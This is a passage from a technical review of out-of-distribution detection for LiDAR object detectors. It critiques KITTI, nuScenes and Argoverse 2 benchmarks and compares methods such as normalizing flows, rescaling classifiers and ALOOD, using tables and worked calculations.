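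These results differ from earlier ones on image classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance performed much worse on the logits than on the backbone features. In earlier work, three of Huang's co-authors had found that a one-class SVM could recognize unknown images from early-layer features, but on early PointPillars features it did not separate known from unknown objects well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the best layer may depend on the architecture, so a developer who switches to another base detector would have to search for it again.

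### The missing shadows

Kösel and colleagues argue that inserted objects do not hide what is behind them and that their points differ in intensity from the surrounding points. A method could use these clues to recognize the insertion instead of the object. Its test result would then be weak evidence of how well it works on the road.

The missing shadow can be large. Suppose a scanner is 1.8 m above the ground and a sidewalk sign 0.9 m tall stands 10 m away. The beam that just clears the sign reaches the ground at 20 m, so a real scan has no ground points for 10 m behind the sign, a strip more than 60 pillars long in PointPillars. Inserting the same sign with Huang and colleagues' method leaves the ground points in that strip, along with any points on a wall behind the sign. Because convolutions mix neighbouring cells, these extra points can affect the feature vector at the sign.

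In the KITTI test, every unknown object was inserted into the scan, and every known object was already there. A score based only on whether an object casts a shadow could therefore reach an AUROC close to 100%.

Huang and colleagues say they leave the shadows out because the detector has already seen similar insertions in training. Detectors of this type commonly train with an augmentation that *Real3D-Aug* (2022) traces to an earlier detector called SECOND. The augmentation adds labelled objects from other training scans unchanged, removing an added object only if it collides with something, and does not model occlusion either.

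This is a reasonable defence of the softmax score. A detector that has learned to recognize shadowless cars and pedestrians should not become less confident just because a shadow is missing. The defence is weaker for the flow and the Mahalanobis distance. These methods compare an object with feature vectors from the training scans, and Huang and colleagues do not say whether those scans included the augmentation. If the scans did not include it, a missing shadow would make an object look unusual.

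The augmentation could also make the detector more confident about inserted objects. It adds only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so during training a clump of points without a shadow is always a foreground object. The detector may learn this cue and report an inserted signboard without a shadow as a pedestrian more readily than a real signboard with one. The missing shadows could therefore make the test too hard for the softmax score and too easy for the flow.

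Two other results suggest that occlusion matters, but neither measures its effect on the KITTI test. *DR.CPO* (2023), which assembles whole objects from partial scans and adds them to training data, found that adding them without occlusion was undesirable. Kösel and colleagues left out the augmentation from SECOND when training their OOD classifier because it made the results worse. They do not explain why, but this could happen if pasted objects produce different features from recorded ones.

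As a control, researchers could insert ordinary cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scans in the same way. If an OOD method flagged these as unknown more often than the original cars and pedestrians, it would be reacting to the insertion. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test. Kösel and colleagues compared seven methods on real unknown objects in nuScenes, and a normalizing flow came last. This is consistent with the flow having relied on signs of insertion in KITTI, but the detector, scanner and objects also differed, and any of these differences could explain the change.

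### Unrealistic intensities

Matching the distribution of intensities corrects an object's overall brightness but not the pattern on its surface. For example, a simulated copy of a sign with a bright reflective face and a dull post could have the right proportions of bright and dull points in the wrong places. Huang and colleagues list realistic intensities as future work, along with placing the objects more sensibly, perhaps using detailed maps.

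Comparing results by source is a rough check on whether unusual intensities make an object easier to flag. If they do, objects from CARLA and Waymo should be easier to flag than those recorded by KITTI's own scanner. For the flow, the average AUROC is 89.5% on the two foreign sources and 88.8% on the two KITTI sources. The gap is even smaller for the softmax score. For the Mahalanobis distance, however, the average is 88.3% on the foreign sources and 79.4% on the KITTI sources.

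So the intensities may have helped the Mahalanobis distance. However, the sources also contain different kinds of objects, and the Mahalanobis distance's low average on KITTI objects is mostly due to the false positives. This comparison cannot measure the effect of shadows, because all four sources lack them.

### Only objects that fool the detector

Keeping only detections above 0.3 makes sense for comparing OOD scores, because the detector would discard weaker boxes anyway. However, the results then apply only to unknown objects that the detector has already mistaken for something else. Huang and colleagues do not report how many insertions failed the conditions. If the detector reported 60 of 100 diggers and 5 of 100 potted plants, the AUROC would not show the difference, although the diggers would cause twelve times as many errors on the road.

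The filter also affects which placements enter the test. The detector may mistake a bike rack for a pedestrian in front of one wall but not another, and the test keeps only the placement that causes the mistake. The other two conditions remove objects that overlap a road user or change the detector's predictions for one. This tends to exclude cases such as a stroller with a person's hands on it, where the stroller and the person form a single cluster of points.

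Each set of scans also depends on the detector used to filter it. With CenterPoint, the same procedure could select different objects and placements, so a difference in AUROC between the two detectors could come from the scans. Huang and colleagues observed that several models consistently misdetected the objects used in their study, but gave no figures.

### Inserted objects with shadows

A newer procedure removes the points that an inserted object would hide. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) used it in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* to build test sets from three existing datasets. Their task is segmentation, in which a network labels every point and gives it an anomaly score instead of predicting boxes.

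The objects come from ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models. Mosco and colleagues removed models that resemble known classes, such as cars and people, and models unsuited to a street, such as airplanes and guitars. The remaining 29 kinds include chairs, bathtubs, vases, tents and wardrobes. Many of these are rarely found on a road, but Mosco and colleagues resized them to imitate debris and other obstacles.

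The method first covers the model's surface densely with points and places the model on a flat surface within 50 m of the scanner. It then projects the model's points and the real scan onto the same range image, a grid with one row per laser beam and 2,048 columns for a full turn. Each cell corresponds to one direction from the scanner. If several points fall into the same cell, the method keeps only the nearest.

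If a point on an inserted chair 12 m away falls in the same cell as a point on the wall behind it, 18 m away, the wall point disappears, which creates the shadow. If the cell instead contains a point on a parked car 8 m away, the chair point disappears. The same rule removes the back of the chair and arranges the remaining points in rows like those of a real scanner.

Inserted objects may still differ from real ones in point density. Each column is 0.18 degrees wide, twice the horizontal step of KITTI's scanner, which recorded the scans for one of the three test sets. Unless the method also thins out the rest of the scan, an inserted chair in these scans will have about half as many points per row as a real one.

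ModelNet objects have no intensities, so Mosco and colleagues calculate them from a simple model of a matt surface:

i = ρ · max(0, −n · r) / d²

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the material, n the direction the surface faces, r the direction of the beam, and d the distance. A wooden table with a reflectivity of 0.40 gets a value of 0.004 at 10 m if its surface directly faces the scanner. The value drops to 0.002 if the surface is turned away by 60 degrees, and to 0.001 if it directly faces the scanner at 20 m. Mosco and colleagues scale these values to the average intensity of the scan and add random noise. By their account, CARLA uses only the distance.

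This only partly answers the objection about intensities. Each kind of object has a single reflectivity, so a chair's metal legs and plastic seat reflect equally well. These reflectivities are estimated from observation and the conventions of rendering software. The inserted objects' intensities stand out more in the 64-beam scans than in the other two test sets, where average intensities are low.

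| Test set | Beams | Scans | Inserted objects, single | Inserted objects, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-OoD | 32 | 6,019 | 2,398 | 7,268 |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD | 40 | 500 | 196 | 586 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | 64 | 4,071 | 1,634 | 4,894 |

Each test set has two versions. In the "single" version, about 40% of scans contain one object on the road. In the "multi" version, about 60% contain one to four objects, which may also be on pavements or in parking areas.

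The test keeps all inserted objects, whether or not the network misclassifies them. Every point gets a score, so an object that the network classifies as part of the road counts as an error instead of being excluded. However, the results do not show how well an OOD score works on the boxes predicted by PointPillars or CenterPoint. All points also count equally, so a nearby wardrobe can influence the result far more than a vase at 40 m.

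### Whether such tests predict results on real objects

Mosco and colleagues also tested on STU, a dataset of real anomalies recorded with a 128-beam scanner. They trained on SemanticKITTI for this test too, so readers can compare the results for inserted and real objects.

All methods in the table use the same type of network. The void classifier has an extra class trained on unlabelled regions, RbA looks for points that don't fit any known class, and the deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks. LIDO, the method Mosco and colleagues propose, trains the network to gather the features of each known class around a prototype. Average precision (AP) is calculated like AUPR-E, with unknown points as the targets.

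| Method | AUROC, inserted objects (SemanticKITTI-OoD, single) | AUROC, real objects (STU) | AP, inserted objects | AP, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 40.4 | 53.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Void classifier | 47.7 | 70.2 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| MaxLogit | 88.7 | 90.9 | 2.49 | 0.97 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.5 | 92.0 | 3.04 | 1.41 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6 | 93.3 | 4.78 | 2.72 |
| LIDO | 93.4 | 95.1 | 10.60 | 27.53 |

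The six methods rank in the same order on inserted and real objects by average precision, and only MaxLogit and Monte Carlo dropout swap places by AUROC. This is encouraging for insertion with proper occlusion, at least as a way to identify very weak methods.

However, results on inserted objects do not predict the size of the differences between methods on real ones. LIDO's average precision is about twice the ensemble's on inserted objects and ten times the ensemble's on real ones. Mosco and colleagues used the STU scans to choose one of LIDO's settings, which may have widened its lead on those scans.

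The ranking of methods also depends on the scanner. On nuScenes-OoD, plain MaxLogit with the same network beat LIDO on both measures, with an AUROC of 90.8% against 89.3% in the single version. Mosco and colleagues attribute LIDO's weaker results there to the sparser scans, which make it harder to learn good prototypes. Tests with objects inserted into 64-beam scans would have poorly predicted the best method for a 32-beam scanner.

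### Generated objects and simulated streets

Another way to insert an object is to start from the camera image. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) uses a generative model to add anomalies from 26 categories to KITTI and KITTI-360 street images, on the grounds that simple cutting and pasting looks less realistic. It then estimates each new object's depth, transfers the object to a 3D grid and accounts for occlusion. The test sets are for networks that predict which grid cells are occupied, so they do not directly provide the LiDAR scans that PointPillars needs.

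*VERIA* (2026) also begins with the image but produces matching camera and LiDAR data for rare classes. It checks whether each new object shows the intended class and has plausible geometry. It aims to improve training on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets. Similar checks could help in building OOD tests, where a detector may flag an object because it looks implausible rather than because its class is unfamiliar.

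Simulating the whole street avoids a boundary between real and inserted points, because the same virtual scanner records known and unknown objects. Taha and colleagues chose the CARLA simulator partly for this reason. They repeat the objection that intensities differ around inserted objects, but they also criticize withholding classes, which limits the unknown objects to those a dataset labels and leaves fewer known classes for training. With CARLA, they could choose both the unknown objects and the known classes. *RareBoost3D* (2025) also uses CARLA to produce LiDAR sequences from eight maps with additional people, bicycles, motorcycles and trucks, but for training rather than testing.

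Results from a fully simulated test may not carry over to real scans. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) gives an idea of how closely a simulation can match a particular sensor. The winning team measured the real scanner's returns in each small range of angles, built scenes with 14 to 35 objects, and modelled occlusion. For the part of the competition that scored realism, they also thinned the points until their distribution over distance matched that of the real scans. Even so, the synthetic trucks were about 8.5 m long, while the real trucks and vans were typically about 6 m long. In an OOD test, an error like this could make a method flag an ordinary truck because of its size.

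## Tests with rare classes withheld from training on nuScenes

An OOD method can recognize an inserted object by its missing shadow or unusual intensities. In 2024, Kösel and colleagues avoided this problem with the nuScenes OOD benchmark, which uses objects the scanner recorded in the street. It treats the rare classes left out of the nuScenes detection task as unknown.

Tests of image detectors usually take known objects from one dataset and unknown objects from another. Kösel and colleagues object that a real street contains both at once. In their benchmark, an unknown object such as a stroller appears in the same scan as known objects such as pedestrians, so a method has to distinguish known from unknown box by box.

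### How the benchmark works

nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with 700 for training and 150 for validation. Kösel and colleagues remove the training scenes that contain unknown objects, so that CenterPoint does not learn to ignore such objects as background.

Withholding the rare classes removes about 35% of the training data, but mean average precision falls only from 55.61 to 54.06. The nuScenes detection score, which also reflects errors in position, size, heading and velocity, falls from 64.13 to 62.90. The OOD results therefore apply to a detector that performs nearly as well as one trained on all the data.

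The test uses the 150 validation scenes because the official test scenes lack the necessary labels. The evaluation includes only detections whose centres lie within 0.5 m of a labelled object's centre. None of the methods changes the detector, so they all score the same detections.

Kösel and colleagues also used the validation scenes to compare design choices for their method, such as which feature map to use. This probably inflates the method's results slightly. The softmax score doesn't benefit in this way because it has no settings to choose.

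Soum-Fontez and colleagues criticize the benchmark because only one in four validation scans contains an unknown object, and because a single 32-beam scanner records few points. If their hit rate of 12.9% for unknown objects also held in the original test, the results would depend on about 580 detections of unknown objects. Many of these would be repeated detections of the same object, because nuScenes has labels for two frames per second and a bin that stays in view for a whole scene contributes about 40 labels.

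### Three quarters of the unknown objects belong to one class

| Unknown class | Labels in the validation scenes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pushable-pullable objects | 3,332 | 73.8% |
| Debris | 620 | 13.7% |
| Bicycle racks | 274 | 6.1% |
| Strollers | 131 | 2.9% |
| Police vehicles | 73 | 1.6% |
| Animals | 37 | 0.8% |
| Ambulances | 30 | 0.7% |
| Personal mobility devices | 16 | 0.4% |
| Wheelchairs | 0 | 0% |

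"Pushable-pullable" is the nuScenes label for things a person can push or pull, such as wheeled bins and shopping carts. A method that recognizes these well will do well on the whole benchmark, even if it does poorly on animals. There are only 37 animal labels, and they could all be of the same animal.

If the detector finds all unknown classes equally often, strollers have a weight of only 2.9% in the overall AUROC. Ranking strollers at random instead of perfectly would lower the AUROC by only 1.5 points. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the unknown objects most likely to have a person in them, and none about wheelchairs.

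Police vehicles are a strange choice of unknown object for a LiDAR test. The scanner doesn't record paint, so a police car differs from an ordinary car mainly by its light bar. Classifying it as a car counts as an error in the benchmark but would usually be harmless on the road.

Kösel and colleagues report a total number of known objects that is exactly 17,000 higher than the sum of the counts for the ten known classes, which suggests a copying error. The sum, 187,528, gives about 42 known objects for every unknown one.

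### SAFE and training on altered images

Kösel and colleagues also proposed a method, later called MMOOD3D, that trains a small classifier to separate known from unknown objects. They adapted the idea from work on camera images. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) added a classifier to an already trained image detector and trained the classifier to tell objects in ordinary photographs from the same objects in slightly altered copies.

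SAFE makes each copy by adding adversarial noise to the photograph x:

x° = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

J is the detector's training loss, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the detector's error. ODIN uses a similar step, but in the direction that raises the softmax score. The classifier learns, without any real unknown objects, to give objects in the original photographs a low score and those in the copies a high one.

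SAFE takes its features from layers that have both a residual connection and batch normalization. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so differences between two inputs are less likely to disappear. Batch normalization subtracts a feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. For a feature with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3 becomes 2. If an unknown object produces a value of 6, it becomes 8, which is far outside the usual range.

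ResNet-50, a common image network, has four layers with both properties. With everyday photographs as known data and images from OpenImages as unknown data, these four layers gave an FPR-95 of 20.1%, compared with 66.1% for 16 other layers chosen at random and 26.7% for all 60 layers together.

With street photographs as known data and the same unknown collection, SAFE reached an FPR-95 of 16.0%. VOS, an earlier method that retrains the detector with artificial outlier features, reached 35.5% with the same type of network. However, SAFE did worse than the maximum softmax score with everyday photographs as known data and unknown images from MS-COCO, where its AUROC was 80.3% compared with 83.5%.

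### Rescaled cars and pedestrians as unknown objects

Kösel and colleagues replace the noise with a change of shape. In each training scan, they exclude known objects with fewer than five points and randomly pick half of the rest. They scale each chosen object's points and labelled box by separate factors for length, width and height. Each factor has an 80% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of lying between 1.5 and 3.

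For example, with factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 2, a car 4.6 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.7 m high becomes an object 1.4 m long, 0.8 m wide and 3.4 m high. About 51% (0.8³) of the rescaled objects shrink in all three directions.

According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Cen and colleagues had already used rescaling in segmentation, training additional outputs on unknown objects that they made by scaling point clouds. Kösel and colleagues wanted their artificial objects to keep some similarity to road users so that they would not resemble buildings. Using a different scaling factor for each direction worked better than using one for all three, lowering FPR-95 from 38.99% to 36.96% and raising AUPR-E from 20.73% to 24.68%.

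The rescaled objects are physically implausible. A car with 200 points that is shrunk to a fifth of its size in every direction still has 200 points, but a real object of that size at the same distance would have about eight. Kösel and colleagues acknowledge that the objects are unlike real LiDAR data but say this affects only training. However, the classifier could learn to react to extremely dense clumps of points, which real unknown objects do not produce.

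For each object, the classifier receives 640 numbers from three sources:

- the 512 features at the object's centre in CenterPoint's last feature map
- the seven numbers that define the box, which a linear layer turns into 64
- the logits and the predicted class, which another linear layer also turns into 64

The classifier has three layers and returns a score g between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln(g) for a rescaled object and −ln(1 − g) for a normal one. A rescaled car with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a normal car with the same score adds 2.30. The classifier adds about 2 milliseconds to the detector's running time.

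Kösel and colleagues include the box and the class in the classifier's input because a contradiction between them, such as a "pedestrian" that is far too large, may reveal an unknown object. But CenterPoint fails to detect many of the rescaled objects used in training, so they train the classifier on labelled boxes instead of predicted ones, including cars with a labelled length of 1.4 m. In the test, the classifier receives boxes predicted by a detector trained only on the sizes of known objects, so a bin reported as a pedestrian may well have a box of ordinary pedestrian size.

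The table compares the method with SAFE.

| | SAFE | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial unknown objects | Known objects with adversarial noise | Known objects with new proportions |
| Source of features | Layers with residual connections and batch normalization | Last feature map |
| Features for each object | Pooled over the box | Interpolated at the box centre |
| Additional input | None | Box, logits and class |
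| Classifier | Three layers | Three layers |

Kösel and colleagues also tried the layers that SAFE recommends, which in the voxel version of CenterPoint are only the early 3D layers. Features from these layers gave an FPR-95 of 56.37%, compared with 36.96% for the last feature map. Kösel and colleagues suggest that later layers contain more information about what an object is.

The comparison does not show that SAFE chose the wrong layers for images. Kösel and colleagues had to sum the 3D features over height to get a bird's-eye-view map, and this sum discards information about an object's vertical shape. Rescaling is also a much larger change than adversarial noise and may be easier to detect in later layers.

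### ALOOD and comparing objects with text

In 2026, Kösel and colleagues argued that rescaling works poorly for unknown objects that are very different from the known ones. Their alternative, ALOOD, trains only on known objects and compares them with text descriptions.

ALOOD uses only the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned from large numbers of captioned images to place matching images and texts close together in one vector space. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector. It is frozen, so its weights do not change while ALOOD is trained.

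Every known object in the training scans is randomly assigned either a simple description, such as "This object is a pedestrian", or a longer one that adds the object's position, dimensions and orientation.

ALOOD then calculates a vector for the object itself. A small convolutional network adapts CenterPoint's last feature map, and the method reads the feature vector f at the object's centre. It mixes in some information about the surroundings:

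f̃ = 0.9 · f + 0.1 · f_scene

The vector f_scene contains the largest value of each feature anywhere in the scan. ALOOD adds 64 numbers calculated from the box, and a final linear layer converts the result u into a vector v in CLIP's space.

Training brings v closer to the descriptions of objects in the same class and moves it away from the others. For N objects in a batch, the contrastive loss is

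L = −(1/N) · Σ_i (1/|P_i|) · Σ_(j in P_i) ln[ e^(sim(v_i, t_j)/τ) / Σ_r e^(sim(v_i, t_r)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, t_j is the text vector of object j, P_i is the set of objects with the same class as object i, and τ is a learned temperature. Suppose a batch contains two cars and a pedestrian, and τ is 0.1. If the first car's vector has similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the two car descriptions and 0.2 to the pedestrian description, its loss is 0.82. If the similarity to the pedestrian description rises to 0.7, the loss rises to 1.05.

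The loss doesn't favor matching a car to its own description over another car's, so the positions and dimensions in the text mainly add variety to the training examples. Kösel and colleagues give a similar explanation for why these details help. Leaving them out raised FPR-95 from 37.26% to 38.56%.

At test time, ALOOD compares v with the simple sentences for the ten known classes. Their vectors stay the same, so the vehicle can store them and doesn't have to run CLIP. The cosine alone did not separate known and unknown objects well enough, so Kösel and colleagues multiply the highest cosine by the length, or norm, of v:

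s = ‖v‖ · max_k sim(v, t_k)

Suppose a known car and an unknown cart both have a highest cosine of 0.3, but v has a length of 20 for the car and 12 for the cart. The car scores 6 and the cart 3.6. Training never includes unknown objects, so their vectors may well be shorter, though this isn't guaranteed.

The length also makes the score simpler. The length of v times its cosine with t_k is the dot product of v with t_k after scaling t_k to length 1. Since v is a linear function of u, so is the score for each class:

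s = max_k (w_k · u + c_k)

This is MaxLogit with a new linear classifier, whose weights w_k depend on CLIP's text vectors. A maximum of linear functions can't rise and then fall along a straight line, so the score can't treat boxes as abnormal both for being too small and for being too large. For example, with everything else unchanged, it can't be highest for a pedestrian box 1.7 m tall and lower for both shorter and taller boxes. The score can still be low for small boxes, which may be enough in a benchmark full of carts and debris.

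### Results with two versions of CenterPoint

Kösel and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of CenterPoint, one that divides the scan into voxels and one that uses pillars. The result for normalizing flows comes from their 2024 paper, which used only the voxel version. The table gives percentages and leaves out AUPR-S, which is above 99% throughout.

| Method | Voxel: FPR-95 | Voxel: AUROC | Voxel: AUPR-E | Pillar: FPR-95 | Pillar: AUROC | Pillar: AUPR-E |
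|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's own confidence | 63.00 | 85.10 | 7.91 | 70.48 | 85.21 | 10.20 |
| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 88.87 | 13.74 | 45.99 | 90.44 | 19.26 |
| ODIN | 48.63 | 87.82 | 11.05 | 56.46 | 88.84 | 14.37 |
| MaxLogit | 55.85 | 85.89 | 10.02 | 66.90 | 85.64 | 11.22 |
| Energy | 73.80 | 82.15 | 5.27 | 89.17 | 78.76 | 5.72 |
| Normalizing flow | 85.88 | 66.98 | 2.98 | – | – | – |
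| Rescaling | 36.96 | 88.96 | 24.68 | 66.74 | 84.17 | 10.17 |
| ALOOD | 37.26 | 90.15 | 21.52 | 38.78 | 91.18 | 24.66 |

On the voxel version, rescaling and the softmax score have almost the same AUROC, but rescaling has a better AUPR-E and an FPR-95 that is 7.6 points lower. ALOOD has nearly the same FPR-95 as rescaling and a slightly higher AUROC.

On the pillar version, the FPR-95 of rescaling rises by 30 points, making it far worse than the softmax score, which requires no training. ALOOD and the softmax score change by less than two points. Kösel and colleagues take this as evidence that ALOOD generalizes better without special tuning.

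They do not investigate why rescaling fails there. One possible reason is that Kösel and colleagues chose the scaling factors for the voxel version, where the factors worked best. Another is that shrinking an object packs its points into very few pillars, which could produce features that real objects never have. Either way, a developer couldn't safely transfer the rescaling classifier to another detector without first testing it on real unknown objects.

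The simpler scores rank in the same order on both versions, with softmax best and energy worst. A made-up example shows a likely reason. A stroller has logits of 1 for bicycle and pedestrian and −6 for the other eight classes, while a distant pedestrian has a logit of 0.2 for pedestrian and −5 for the other nine.

| Detection | Maximum softmax | MaxLogit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroller | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
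| Distant pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A higher value means more normal in all three columns, so only the softmax score ranks the pedestrian as more normal than the stroller. The pedestrian's few points lower its MaxLogit and energy scores, and the stroller's resemblance to two classes also raises its energy score. This goes against the simplest form of the familiarity hypothesis, since the size of the logits is a worse guide here than the conflict between classes.

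The AUPR-E values for the two detector versions are not directly comparable, because the pillar version may report a larger share of unknown objects, which would raise AUPR-E for every method. The softmax score's results fit this explanation, since its AUPR-S fell slightly on the pillar version even though its AUROC rose.

The gap of 0.3 points between the two trained methods, rescaling and ALOOD, is no reason to prefer either. Kösel and colleagues report single values for ALOOD, without a spread over repeated runs. When they replaced ALOOD's final linear layer with a small network that had no nonlinear steps, FPR-95 rose by about five points, from 37.26% to 42.50%, even though such a network can't represent anything that a single linear layer can't.

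### How much the box contributes

Both papers include ablations, which are tests with parts of a method removed. The table shows results for the voxel version.

| Method and input | FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 88.87 | 13.74 |
| Rescaling, feature vector only | 39.51 | 88.58 | 20.82 |
| Rescaling, feature vector and box | 38.97 | 88.56 | 20.54 |
| Rescaling, feature vector, logits and class | 37.97 | 88.84 | 23.88 |
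| Rescaling, all inputs | 36.96 | 88.96 | 24.68 |
| ALOOD without the box | 46.39 | 88.71 | 13.10 |
| ALOOD, all inputs | 37.26 | 90.15 | 21.52 |

For rescaling, adding the box last lowers FPR-95 by only one point, while the feature vector alone provides two thirds of the improvement over the softmax score. The box may not help more because training uses labelled boxes and the test uses predicted ones.

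ALOOD's advantage over the softmax score depends entirely on the box. Without the box, ALOOD is slightly worse on all three metrics. Adding it lowers FPR-95 by nine points and raises AUPR-E by eight. The result on this benchmark therefore does not show that CLIP's knowledge of language makes unknown objects easier to detect. Training the same network on the same inputs with ordinary class labels instead of text would be a useful control, but Kösel and colleagues do not report one.

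The seven "box geometry" numbers include position and heading as well as size. Position could help by correcting for distance, since faraway objects have weaker features whether they are known or unknown. The ablations add or remove all seven numbers together, so they don't isolate the gain from size.

Some geometric information remains when the box is removed. CenterPoint calculates its boxes from the same feature map that the feature vector comes from, so the vector must contain some information about size. This probably explains why the rescaling classifier does fairly well without the box, since its artificial unknown objects differ from the known ones in size and proportions.

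The other parts of ALOOD matter less. Adding the scene vector to the full method lowers FPR-95 by only 0.04 percentage points. The small convolutional network, modeled on SAFE, lowers FPR-95 from 40.18% to 37.26% when the other parts are present but raises it from 46.20% to 47.72% when they are not.

### Why the normalizing flow came last

On KITTI, the normalizing flow of Huang and colleagues had the best overall AUROC, at 90.3%. On nuScenes, a flow of the same type reached only 66.98%. The softmax score performed about equally well in both tests, so the nuScenes benchmark isn't harder for every method.

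Unstable training explains part of the difference. Kösel and colleagues trained the flow five times with different random starting points, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 13.4 points. Huang and colleagues found a spread of only 0.5 points over three repeats. The nuScenes flow has at least 25 million weights, about a hundred times as many as the rescaling classifier. But even a run one standard deviation above the average would reach only 80%, so instability does not explain the whole difference.

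The rescaling classifier reached an AUROC of 88.58% using only the feature vector from the same map. CenterPoint's features therefore contain information that separates known from unknown objects, but the flow does not use it, so the features do not seem to be the main problem. The classifier was trained on examples of objects to flag, while the flow only learned which feature vectors are common.

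The known classes may matter more. KITTI has three (cars, pedestrians and cyclists), while nuScenes has ten, including traffic cones, barriers and construction vehicles. The flow learns one density for all the known classes, so a wheeled bin would look normal if its features resembled those of a barrier. With only KITTI's classes, there would be fewer known objects for the bin to resemble.

The unknown objects also differ. On KITTI, the flow's AUROC ranged from 85% to 94% depending on the source of the unknown objects, and even the lowest value was far above the nuScenes result. However, none of the KITTI groups consisted mainly of carts and bins, and all of them consisted of inserted objects, which the flow may have detected by their missing shadows.

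Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a more general weakness. Flows for images learn generic transformations and correlations between neighbouring pixels, but little about what the images show. Both LiDAR studies applied their flows to single feature vectors, which have no neighbouring pixels. A similar weakness could exist there, but an explanation based on it would have to account for why the flow worked on KITTI.

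No experiment has separated these explanations. Inserting the KITTI test's foreign objects into nuScenes scans is difficult because the scanners differ, but researchers could test for signs of insertion by placing known and unknown nuScenes objects in other nuScenes scans. Testing a flow on the pillar version of CenterPoint would also help, because that version is closer to PointPillars. Kösel and colleagues left flows out of their comparison.

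### Most alarms would be false

An FPR-95 of 37% means that the method flags 63% of the unknown objects that the detector reports, but also wrongly flags 5% of the known ones. Because known objects are much more common, that 5% can amount to many false alarms.

With 42 known objects for every unknown one, the method flags 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 known objects for every 0.63 unknown objects. The share of false alarms is

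2.1 / (2.1 + 0.63) = 77%

Roughly three in four alarms are therefore false, assuming the detector finds known and unknown objects equally often. This assumption is needed because the ratio of 42 to 1 comes from the labels, while the method scores only detected objects.

The published results show that this assumption is too optimistic. Let p be the share of unknown objects among all hits. At a threshold that accepts a share f of the unknown objects, the accepted unknown objects make up p · f of all hits. Their share of the accepted detections is at least as large, since there can't be more accepted detections than hits. Averaging over all thresholds, evenly spaced by the share of known objects accepted, gives

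1 − AUPR-S ≥ p · (1 − AUROC)

For the softmax score on the voxel version, 1 − AUPR-S is 0.21% and 1 − AUROC is 11.13%, so p can't be much more than 1.9%, which means there are at least 50 known hits for every unknown one. Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured hit rates on nuScenes of 45.0% for known objects and 12.9% for unknown ones, which would give about 145 known hits per unknown one. They used their own detector and evaluation settings, so this ratio may not apply exactly.

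| Basis for the ratio | Known hits per unknown hit | False alarms per correct alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hit rates | 42 | 3.3 | 77% |
| Minimum from AUPR-S and AUROC | 50 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Hit rates of Soum-Fontez and colleagues | 145 | 11.5 | 92% |

A better OOD score would only modestly reduce the share of false alarms. At a ratio of 50 to 1, 82% of alarms are false with the softmax score (FPR-95 of 44.6%), compared with 80% with rescaling. Even a method that flagged every unknown object at this threshold would produce five false alarms for every two correct ones.

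Accepting 95% of known objects is too low a target when unknown objects are this rare. Accepting 99% would reduce the false alarms to 0.5 for every unknown object correctly flagged, but the method would also flag fewer unknown objects. Neither paper reports how many it would still flag.

The calculation also leaves out detections that match no label, such as a signboard reported as a pedestrian. Flagging these would be useful on the road, so if the detector makes many such errors, the true share of useless alarms could be lower.

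## Controlled comparisons on Argoverse 2: test settings and synthetic training objects

The methods compared on nuScenes differ in several ways at once, so their results don't show how much depends on the choice of artificial unknown objects and how much on the test settings. In the September 2025 version of HD-OOD3D, Soum-Fontez and colleagues studied both questions on Argoverse 2 by keeping the detector and the added network fixed while changing first the test settings and then the training examples.

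### Known and unknown classes

Argoverse 2 combines two 32-beam scanners, so its scans are denser than those of nuScenes. Soum-Fontez and colleagues treat 15 common classes as known, including regular vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists, buses, signs and construction cones. The 11 unknown classes are motorcycles, motorcyclists, wheeled riders, school buses, articulated buses, truck cabs, message board trailers, mobile pedestrian crossing signs, strollers, wheelchairs and dogs. The validation scans contain 1,391,546 known and 28,271 unknown objects, or about 49 known objects for each unknown one.

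Many of the unknown classes closely resemble a known one. For example, a school bus looks like a bus, and a motorcyclist looks like a bicyclist. The test is therefore more informative about unfamiliar road users and vehicles than about debris.

The base detector is CenterPoint, which reached a mean average precision of 35.2 on the known classes. Soum-Fontez and colleagues froze it and trained a three-layer network to give each detection an OOD score. The network adds about 500,000 parameters to the detector's 30 million and a few milliseconds to its 50-millisecond runtime.

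In the main comparison, the small network that flags unknown objects learns from their true labels in the training scans. It therefore sees real examples of classes that CenterPoint was not trained to detect, such as strollers. The results measure how well the network performs with these examples, which a developer would not have for a truly new object.

### What HD-OOD3D changes

Soum-Fontez and colleagues list four differences between HD-OOD3D and MMOOD3D, the earlier classifier that Kösel and colleagues trained on rescaled objects. HD-OOD3D takes 512 features per object instead of 192, interpolates them at the predicted centre, uses a focal loss, and applies max-pooling to the feature map.

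The focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies well. If p is the score of the correct answer, it replaces −ln(p) with

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln(p)

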